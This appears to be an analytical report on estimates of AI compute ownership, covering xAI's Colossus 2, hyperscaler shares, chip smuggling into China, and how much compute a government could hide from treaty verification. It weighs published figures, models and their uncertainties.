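In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced that the company's Colossus 2 data centre had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI responded with a satellite image that showed only about 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later gave exact figures in its filing for a stock market listing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches them to the images. The filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips drawing 210 MW, and Epoch AI believes only this cluster was running in January. Epoch AI dates a second cluster of similar size to April. With an allowance for other computing equipment, the site had 239 MW of IT power when Musk announced 1 GW. Epoch AI's estimate does not reach 946 MW until June.

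The 350 MW figure was therefore much closer than Musk's, but it was also well above the power of the computers then running. Builders install cooling before the chips arrive, so counting cooling units during construction tends to overestimate the installed compute.

SemiAnalysis had made a better estimate months earlier. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 chillers on the site in August 2025, put their capacity at roughly 200 MW and judged that enough for about 110,000 GB200s. The filing gave almost the same numbers. SemiAnalysis' estimate is the most accurate in the table, but it may have had hints about the number of chips, since Musk often posts about the site.

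Epoch AI's separate calculation from the cooling equipment at Colossus 2 offers a further test. For June it gives about 850 MW of IT power, 10% less than the 946 MW derived from the filing. Epoch AI's current figures for the site can't be used as a test, because they are the filing's figures multiplied by 1.14.

The evidence from other sites is weaker. Some of the reference values behind the cooling model's 77% to 118% range were themselves estimates. At the Abilene site, the highest of Epoch AI's six power figures was 37% above the lowest. This gap shows how much the sources disagreed, but all six figures could still be too high or too low.

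### Why the hyperscalers' share rose to 71%

Published shares can also change without any new chip purchases. When Epoch AI launched its ownership data in 2026, its newsletter put the five American hyperscalers at about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI now gives 71% for the end of 2025, up from 63%.

The likely reason is that Epoch AI stopped double counting Oracle's chips in April, which took about 1 million H100e off the world total. Epoch AI doesn't link this correction to the new share, but the figures are consistent with that explanation. The five companies' 14.2 million H100e are 71% of the corrected total of 20 million and 68% of the earlier total of 21 million. If the world total for the start of 2024 was also about 5% too high, a share of 63% would have appeared as 60%.

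The cut in Amazon's chips can't have caused the increase, since it would have lowered the hyperscalers' share. Anyone who compared the two headlines without reading the changelog might have thought that the five companies had gained about four points in a few weeks, which could be a false alarm for someone watching a threshold.

Most of the rise in the world total from 15 million to 20 million H100e probably came from new chips rather than revisions. When Epoch AI built the January estimate, Nvidia had reported revenue only to October 2025. With sales growing about 2.5-fold a year, the last quarter of 2025 alone would account for roughly 4 million of the extra 5 million. The revisions also partly offset one another, since Epoch AI raised its figure for Google's TPUs in January and lowered its figure for Amazon's chips two months later.

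Coverage figures need the same caution. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that the sites in Epoch AI's data-centre database held about 27% of the world's AI compute in July 2026. The figure for September was 44%. Large data centres opened over the summer, but the database also grew from just over 60 sites to 86.

One revision barely changed the estimate. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the United States held about 75% of the world's frontier AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to 何. Its newer figure is 72%, based on customs records, which are informative because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips. The two figures don't cover exactly the same thing, but it would be surprising if either were far off.

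### Anthropic's training runs

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point.

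An outsider could be wrong about the size of a training run by a factor of four and still have the right number for Anthropic's chips. Training compute is the number of operations in one training run, whereas a compute share depends on how many operations per second all of an actor's chips can perform. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 30 hours. In practice, a developer trains a model on a fraction of its chips for weeks or months, while the others serve customers or run experiments.

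Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov thought that 25,000 H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic were more likely. This halved the estimate of chips and, because an H100 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, cut the estimate of training compute to a quarter. Neither change affects the estimate of Anthropic's compute share, because Epoch AI calculates the company's total from its power capacity and not from its models.

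### How much can so few cases show?

The two best tests of chip-count estimates are Amazon's Trainium2, where the estimate was off by 79%, and Nvidia's Blackwell, where it was off by 15%. One estimate was too high and the other too low, so they show no consistent bias, though two cases could hardly reveal one. Amazon's chips may have been harder to count because the company reports no chip sales and its buildings have no visible cooling fans, whereas Nvidia reports its AI revenue.

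So few cases also can't show whether the 90% intervals are wide enough. Three disclosures would all fall inside their intervals 73% of the time if the intervals were accurate, but this would still happen one time in eight if each interval had only a 50% chance of containing the truth. It would take 14 hits in a row, all from unrelated estimates, to be 95% confident that the intervals contain the truth at least 80% of the time.

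The checked cases are also a skewed sample. Amazon and Nvidia volunteered their figures, presumably because high sales please investors, and SpaceX published its figures because it was selling shares. A company without such a motive has good reason not to disclose. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's training figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and chip holdings are sensitive for much the same reason.

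The most important gap in the evidence concerns Google, the largest owner and the company nearest to a majority. Google has never disclosed how many TPUs it has, though they are its main holdings. When Epoch AI raised its estimate of their computing power by 36% in January, outsiders had no official count to check either the old figure or the new one against.

Chinese figures are mostly in the same position, though Cambricon is a partial exception. Analysts had estimated that it shipped 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024, and its annual report implies production of 25,042 chips. But that figure covers all its products, and Epoch AI thinks Cambricon also sold almost 14,000 small chips that year. The numbers match only if those small chips came from existing stock. No comparable disclosure exists for Huawei.

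The US Federal Reserve (2026) charted AI clusters using Epoch AI's data and treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters. Even the type of chip is often unknown. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of what hardware was used for at least 40% of top models. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer it found whose training documents mention Huawei's Ascend chips, although press reports have linked others, such as DeepSeek, to these chips.

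Better evidence may never appear for estimates of deliberately hidden compute. Epoch AI can compare its count of smuggled chips only with other researchers' estimates, which could share its mistakes. Smugglers and secret programmes don't publish the true figures, so the largest errors may never appear in a table like the one above.

The estimated world total of AI chips can be checked without the owners' cooperation. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* calculates how much memory, packaging and wafer capacity the estimated chips would have used, and compares the result with analysts' estimates of supply. A large mismatch would suggest that the total is wrong, but it would not show who has the missing chips.

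## How many smuggled chips do the counts miss or misplace?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by making slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers, but tighter rules in October 2023 restricted those too. In April 2025 the United States also restricted the much slower H20. It lifted that restriction in July 2025, but China then limited imports of the chip.

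These rules give smugglers a reason to divert chips, which means passing them from the declared buyer to someone else. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, about 3% of the world total, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods, one based on known cases of chips leaving their declared buyers and the other on the market for restricted chips inside China.

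### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI compiled twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, using indictments, a plea deal and news investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Most are small, and the smallest involves a student with six chips. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 H100e, nearly nine-tenths of the total.

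Much smuggling presumably goes unnoticed, so Epoch AI divides the known amount by a detection rate, the fraction of all diverted compute that investigators and journalists have found. Nobody knows this rate, but Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%.

It also lowers the count of known cases, since some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It applies a further discount of about a fifth for inaccurate reporting. Taking the middle of each range reduces the known total from about 280,000 H100e to about 150,000.

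| Detection rate | 280,000 H100e ÷ rate | 150,000 H100e ÷ rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.12 million | 600,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The last column is a rough reconstruction, but it comes close to Epoch AI's simulation, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Correcting the cases roughly halves the estimate. The choice of detection rate, which is a guess, can change the estimate by a factor of eight, so it accounts for nearly all of the interval's width.

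The report gives the guess an upper limit of 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote, which also gives a median of 24.5%. The 60% limit fits that median better. If the distribution is log-normal, like the one Epoch AI uses for chip prices, the median is the square root of the product of the two limits, which is 24.5% for 10% and 60% but 28% for 10% and 80%. The simulation may therefore have used 60%. This would change only the low end of the estimate, raising it from 190,000 H100e to 250,000 (150,000 ÷ 0.6).

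Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but there is no direct evidence of the detection rate for chips. Detection also takes time, and other schemes from 2025 may still be under investigation. In the Supermicro case, the US Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the company's customer long before an indictment made the allegations public.

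A detection rate of 25% also means that there are three undetected H100e for every known one. Since the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases dominate the known total, this amounts to about six more schemes of their size. Schemes that large are probably easier to detect than small ones. If investigators have already found most of them, applying a single rate to all schemes gives too high an estimate.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

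In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026) and is due to stand trial in March 2027 (Ron Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

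Supermicro is not a defendant. It told reporters that it had cooperated with investigators, according to StratNews Global, and it has cut ties with all three accused.

Sun's plea is strong evidence of a scheme, but it leaves the number of chips uncertain. Epoch AI counts the full $2.5 billion as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifically alleges only that $510 million of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, which at the same price would be about 29,000 H100e. But it also alleges that most of the servers the customer ordered through the defendants went to China, so the true figure could be much higher.

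The Megaspeed figure is the difference between two counts. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nobody has shown publicly where those chips are. They could be in China, but they could also be in storage or at a site that Nvidia's count left out.

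The US government has taken action against Megaspeed without publicly proving that it diverted any chips. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to a joint statement by the two departments (2026). On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, so that anyone selling it American chips needs a licence that the department will probably refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against the company.

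Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore's government is still investigating whether the company broke local laws. Megaspeed has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the census found all 50,000 missing chips outside China, the known total would fall from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000.

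### Counting sellers in China

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise, and journalists can find them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch AI's resale method multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one sells:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that pass through sellers

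For 2024, Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers. For 2025, it widens the interval to 20 to 200 because fewer reports that year gave a number. The range for volume is far wider, at 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. Epoch AI allows higher volumes for the months of the H20 ban in 2025 because the *Financial Times* reported that one reseller had sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that time. Some Chinese companies may import chips without going through a seller, so Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle about 82% of the chips.

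Suppose 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips in 2024. Both numbers are near the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. Sales would then be 120,000 chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000. With 150 sellers and 12,000 chips each, sales alone would be 1.8 million.

The width of the estimated range also depends on how the simulation treats differences between sellers. Independent draws for each seller would make the total look more certain than it is, while a single draw for all sellers would make the range unrealistically wide. Epoch AI compromised by combining a factor shared across the whole market with some variation between sellers.

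The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its data are weak because a shop that claims to have chips may have none, and several brokers may be offering the same batch.

### Combining the two methods

In each round of the simulation, Epoch AI draws one value from each method and takes a weighted average, with more weight on the diversion method because indictments contain specific quantities. This produces the published median of 660,000 H100e.

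That is higher than the two medians would suggest, because both distributions have a long upper tail. A very high draw from one method raises the average by more than a very low draw reduces it. Based on the medians alone, 530,000 and 700,000, the average should fall below their midpoint of 615,000 because diversion gets more weight.

Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. The methods share some evidence, since five of the smaller cases appear in both datasets, and the chips the *Financial Times* found on sale in China may include some from the Supermicro case. If Epoch AI had instead picked one method at random in each round, the upper limit would have been between 1.6 million and 2.3 million, and the lower limit between 180,000 and 230,000.

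The lower limit of Epoch AI's published interval is 290,000 H100e, so its model implies slightly more than a 5% chance that the true total is 300,000 or less. Epoch AI's commentary nevertheless calls it almost certain that the total is above 300,000.

### How much do other estimates add?

In an earlier report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities on offer implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

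The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at a cumulative 452,000 H100e. The medians for each year, in H100e, are:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

(Epoch AI's yearly medians don't add up exactly because the median of a sum is not the sum of the medians.)

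The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took the number of sellers in 2024 and the usual range of chips per seller from CNAS. All three also rely on much the same news investigations, so if those reports exaggerated the market, all three estimates would be too high.

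Most of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from the assumed mix of chips, since their chip counts for 2025 are closer, at 216,000 and 280,000. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled that year were the faster Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. ChinaTalk also counts each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as a full H100e, although CNAS assumed that about a third were older and much slower A100s. If ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's conversion for 2024, its total would be about 415,000.

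ChinaTalk's 90% interval, 193,500 to 1.345 million H100e, comes from adding the two years' lower limits (17,500 + 176,000) and upper limits (780,000 + 565,000). This makes the interval too wide unless the errors in the two years move together.

A single news story can also change these estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30% from 240,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment became public. The indictment need not have raised the estimate. A model in which investigators find a quarter of all smuggling already allows for large undiscovered schemes, so the discovery of one might show only that the detection rate was higher than assumed.

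Customs data provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e at the price implied by Epoch's Supermicro figures, about $17,700 per H100e. Trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a third country, and this comparison covers only one route into China. Still, the gap makes a total of only a few tens of thousands of smuggled H100e hard to believe.

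C4ADS (2026), a report by an American research group that studies illicit networks, also says its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips. It examined six months of government records and counted only chips that the available documents explicitly mention.

### China's compute with and without smuggled chips

ChinaTalk also estimated that China legally imported about 460,000 H100e of compute and got another 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers, mostly in Huawei's Ascend chips. The largest import was about 1.5 million H20s, which add up to only 224,000 H100e because each chip is so slow.

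| Source of compute | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 2.3% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 4.5% |
| Total without smuggled chips | 1.36 million | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 2.3% |
| Total with smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |

With Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100e, China's share would be 10.1%. The limits of Epoch AI's interval give 8.3% and 14.8%.

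ChinaTalk's 6.8%, which excludes smuggled chips, is higher than Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies, mainly because ChinaTalk includes more chips. It counts about 203,000 H100e from Chinese designers other than Huawei and about 62,000 from A100s that Nvidia sold in China before the controls began. Without these, its total is 1.1 million H100e, or 5.5%. The closer match doesn't independently confirm either estimate, because ChinaTalk took many of its other figures from Epoch AI.

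Epoch AI's customs-based estimate puts about 10% of the world's AI compute in China, which is closer to the shares that include smuggled chips than to those that exclude them. This may be because Chinese customs records include some smuggled chips, as the Malaysian figures suggest, though the estimate also covers a different period.

An official figure for China's AI compute is too ambiguous to show whether the government counted smuggled chips. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put the total at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second.) That would equal about 800,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, or 1.6 million at their 16-bit speed. The comment doesn't give the number format, and the difference between the two results is larger than the median estimate of smuggled compute.

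ChinaTalk also notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, which could make them less useful than the same chips bought legally. The H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it may be better than an H100 at running trained models, so the table probably understates how useful China's legal imports are for that purpose.

The table leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are not smuggled. US rules have generally permitted these rentals, with restrictions on certain uses and customers. ChinaTalk estimates that they give Chinese companies access to about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Including them brings ChinaTalk's total to 2.8 million H100e, or about 14% of the world's compute, but that total combines chips that Chinese companies own with chips they rent.

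ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on the computing needs of Chinese AI models, also came to about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors compared their results only after finishing. The match supports the total but is little evidence of how many chips were smuggled, since the same total could include fewer smuggled chips and more rented ones.

Renting chips may now become harder. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule in November requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule aims to limit Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips outside China.

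### Misassigned chips and uncounted chips

Epoch AI's world total includes smuggled Nvidia chips, because the count starts from Nvidia's revenue, but it lists them under buyers outside China. Chips that Epoch AI does not cover, such as those from small Chinese designers, are missing from both their owners' totals and the world total.

The two errors need different corrections. Let A be the compute that an estimate assigns to an actor, T the estimated world total and x the actor's hidden compute. The actor's true share is:

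(A + x) ÷ T, if the hidden chips were misassigned

(A + x) ÷ (T + x), if they were uncounted

For China, it makes little difference whether the hidden chips were misassigned to other owners or not counted at all. If 1.1 million H100e are attributed to China, another 660,000 are hidden, and the counted world total is 20 million, China's share is 8.8% if the hidden chips were misassigned and 8.5% if they were uncounted. The difference is larger for an actor with a large share. An actor with 9 million of the 20 million and another 1 million hidden would have 50% if the hidden chips were misassigned and 47.6% if they were uncounted. Near one half, correcting for a misassigned chip raises the actor's share by about twice as much as correcting for an uncounted one, because it also reduces everyone else's total.

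The misassigned chips are probably in the "Other" category of Epoch AI's ownership data. That category covers more than 3 million H100e of Nvidia compute. The known cases involve smaller companies in Southeast Asia, and there is no sign that hyperscalers passed chips on. If all 660,000 smuggled H100e came from this category, about a fifth of its compute would be in China, and the hyperscalers' shares would not change.

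This also provides a rough check on the highest smuggling estimates. The 2.8 million H100e implied by a 10% detection rate, before other corrections, would take up almost the whole category and leave hardly anything for its many legitimate neoclouds and national projects. Even 1.6 million would be about half of it. Nobody can measure the detection rate directly, but the number of chips Nvidia sold to smaller buyers limits how low the rate could have been.

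## How much compute could a government hold in secret?

Most of the AI compute that outsiders can see belongs to companies. In Epoch AI's data set of AI supercomputers, the private share of computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Computing power grew 2.7-fold a year in private clusters and 1.8-fold a year in those of governments and universities.

The data set can include only systems that somebody has described in public. Epoch AI draws its entries from press releases, news reports and company statements, and rates how certain each system is. Even rumoured systems can be included, such as a $200 billion Meta campus that Epoch AI marks as unlikely. A classified system that nobody has mentioned cannot appear, so the 80% may be too high. Ownership is also hard to label at some sites. The Emirati company G42 is to build a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that American companies are to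 help operate, and Epoch AI lists it as "public/private".

A computer that does secret work can still be publicly known. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, runs classified nuclear-weapons simulations, but the laboratory publishes its specifications. It has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, so it counts as about 44,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the world total at the end of 2025.

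### Budgets and contracts

The United States publishes its total intelligence spending but not how much of it goes to computers. The total for the 2024 fiscal year was $106.3 billion, including military intelligence. A detailed breakdown last became public in 2013, long before the current boom in AI chips, when Edward Snowden leaked that year's budget.

A B200 costs about $37,000, which works out to $14,800 per H100e. If the agencies had spent a tenth of their total 2024 budget on B200s, they would have bought about 720,000 H100e, or 3.6% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Half of that stock would have cost $148 billion, not counting servers and buildings. That is more than the whole intelligence budget and about 70% of the Compute revenue that Nvidia reported from early 2024 to October 2025. The Pentagon has a much larger budget and could spread the cost over several years, but Nvidia's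 investors would presumably want to know who was buying.

American agencies also rent computing power. A 2022 Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, lets Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for work up to the top-secret level. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of new capacity for US government customers, with construction starting in 2026. Some of this capacity is for secret and top-secret work, and the rest is for less sensitive uses. If all 1.3 GW were IT power and provided as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2, the new capacity would be about 1.5 million H100e. That is nearly 8% of the 2025 world total, though the share will be smaller by the time the buildings open.

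An ownership table would list all of these chips as Amazon's. Epoch AI acknowledges, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. The US government may therefore find it easier to hide compute by renting it from a company whose chips are already counted than by building a secret site.

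Evidence about China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comes mainly from published tenders. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents and concludes that the PLA is acquiring advanced American chips. WireScreen, which analyses Chinese business records, found 58 records involving the H100. The largest contract it documents, worth about $55 million, is to supply the National University of Defense Technology with a 474-node cluster. That sum would buy roughly 3,100 H100e at about $17,700 each, the price implied by the Supermicro smuggling case.

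The PLA's public tenders cover only a tiny amount of compute, but the PLA is unlikely to advertise its most sensitive purchases, so the tenders don't show the most it could hold. The PLA also rents compute. WireScreen reports that the PLA's logistics force agreed to buy about $2.8 million of GPU time from Paratera, a commercial provider. The chips stay in an ordinary data centre, and the military sends its jobs there.

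China's national targets are little help in finding a hidden holding. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) describes a state-directed build-out with a goal of 105 exaflops of AI compute for 2025 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). That equals about 53,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed or 106,000 at 16 bits. A ChinaTalk reader cited an official total for the end of 2025 that is 15 times the goal. China may have far exceeded the goal, or the two figures may use different number formats. Both figures also combine state and commercial compute.

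### Supercomputers missing from the list

The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by a standard test, but it includes only those whose owners submit a result. In October 2021 the trade press reported that China had two exascale machines, which perform at least 10¹⁸ high-precision operations per second. They were Tianhe-3 and a new Sunway system in Wuxi, which had reportedly reached that speed in March. Neither appeared on the list, whose first exascale entry was the American computer Frontier in May 2022.

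The Sunway machine's own users confirmed its power. In November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, for simulating a quantum computer on it, and the team had to describe the machine to explain the result. China had a plausible reason to be discreet, since the United States had put several Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List that April.

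The secret Sunway machine probably counts as only a few thousand H100e, which is less than the word "exascale" suggests. The prize-winning team reported 4.4 exaflops in mixed precision, about as much as 2,200 H100s could do at their peak 8-bit speed, and the Sunway's own peak is higher than what it sustained in that calculation. Scientific supercomputers use much of their silicon for high-precision arithmetic that AI hardly needs, so a country could leave out several of them without much effect on its compute share.

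### Two million dies under another name

The dies that TSMC made for Huawei are a much larger case. US rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, but in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

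The number of TSMC dies that Huawei had obtained through shell companies became public only months later. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* describes how late the United States learned that it was more than 2 million. Ascend chips made from 2 million dies would provide around 700,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis' higher count of 2.9 million dies would bring that to about a million.

Those amounts are 3% to 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The stock tripled during that year, so they would have been 10% to 15% of it at the end of 2024, soon after the discovery. Although Huawei is a company rather than a government, and many of the dies still needed memory and packaging, this is the best evidence that a buyer can hide a holding of that size from the US government and, apparently, from the manufacturer. TSMC had a full record of the sales, but under the wrong customer's name, and the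 record was corrected only after a physical inspection of the finished product.

### Supply, power and people

According to the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), compute needs a lot of physical equipment, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. This is the general reason to expect that large holdings will come to light.

TSMC makes and packages most advanced AI chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make large quantities of the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, building a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today. A government that wants a large secret stock must therefore buy chips that are already counted in the world total under other owners, as most smuggled chips are.

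China is a partial exception because SMIC makes some AI chips there, and a secret state order might never appear in company accounts. But the low yields described by the House Select Committee on China and the shortage of memory would limit a secret programme just as they limit Huawei.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so a million would need 1.3 GW. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, and that a state might therefore generate substantial power in secret. A million H100s would need several such reactors. But chips three years newer than the H100 would need only about 320 MW for the same work, because the computing that new chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year.

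A government could also put its computers where heavy power use is normal. *How to Catch a GPU* cites US statistics on 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW and individual capacities of up to 500 MW. In a utility's records, a steady load at such a site would look much the same whether the machines were mining or training an AI model. A steelworks with a large grid connection might also work, although its owner would have to stop making steel or find more power.

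*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding a data centre underwater would be a much harder way to evade a treaty than the alternatives. An underwater site would be easiest to detect during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and ship-tracking signals reveal where cable-laying vessels go. Builders could disguise an underground site as a mine or civil engineering work, and technicians could reach its hardware much more easily.

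People who work on a secret project could also reveal it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a secret network split into tens of thousands of sites, each too small to attract attention. Technicians would have to visit every site, and MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, argues that nobody could guarantee their silence. This is persuasive for such a network, but less so for a few military bases with vetted staff. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most Americans first heard of it when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, although Soviet intelligence had known about it for years.

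These limits become much tighter as a holding grows. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Suppose that a government splits its compute into *n* sites of 100,000 H100e, and that outsiders have a probability *q* of discovering any one site in a given year. If the discoveries are independent, the probability that every site stays hidden for the year is:

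(1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 5%, a government with a million H100e in ten sites has a 60% chance of keeping them all hidden. With 10 million H100e in a hundred sites, the chance is 0.6%. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate. The calculation also assumes that discoveries are independent, which is unlikely. A single contractor might expose many sites at once, though finding an isolated site might reveal nothing about the others.

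### Estimates of hidden compute

*How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to derive a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Named companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e in that data. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners. The paper assumes that researchers could trace most of these too, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. On that assumption, a hidden cluster could not be much larger than a million H100e, or about 5% of the world total.

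The step from 4.5 million to one million is a judgement, and the paper doesn't show the reasoning behind it. The 15.7 million is also less certain than "traced" implies, because Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide Nvidia's sales among the hyperscalers, and nobody has followed each chip to a building. The limit applies only to chips with no known owner, so it doesn't cover a government's secret use of a known company's chips.

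In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Because either government might cheat, the group modelled a covert Chinese project that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement.

According to an estimate quoted in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a secret government project could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval and assumes that both governments are competent. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100e, before any allowance for detection. That would be about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029 in the scenario, and would have been 7.5% of the stock at the end of 2025.

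The AI Futures Project expects such a small covert project to progress slowly. Its best guess is that having a tenth of the compute would slow an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) by a factor of six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The covert project would therefore have to stay hidden for years. The group estimates a less than 10% chance that it would both escape detection and advance fast enough to win, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

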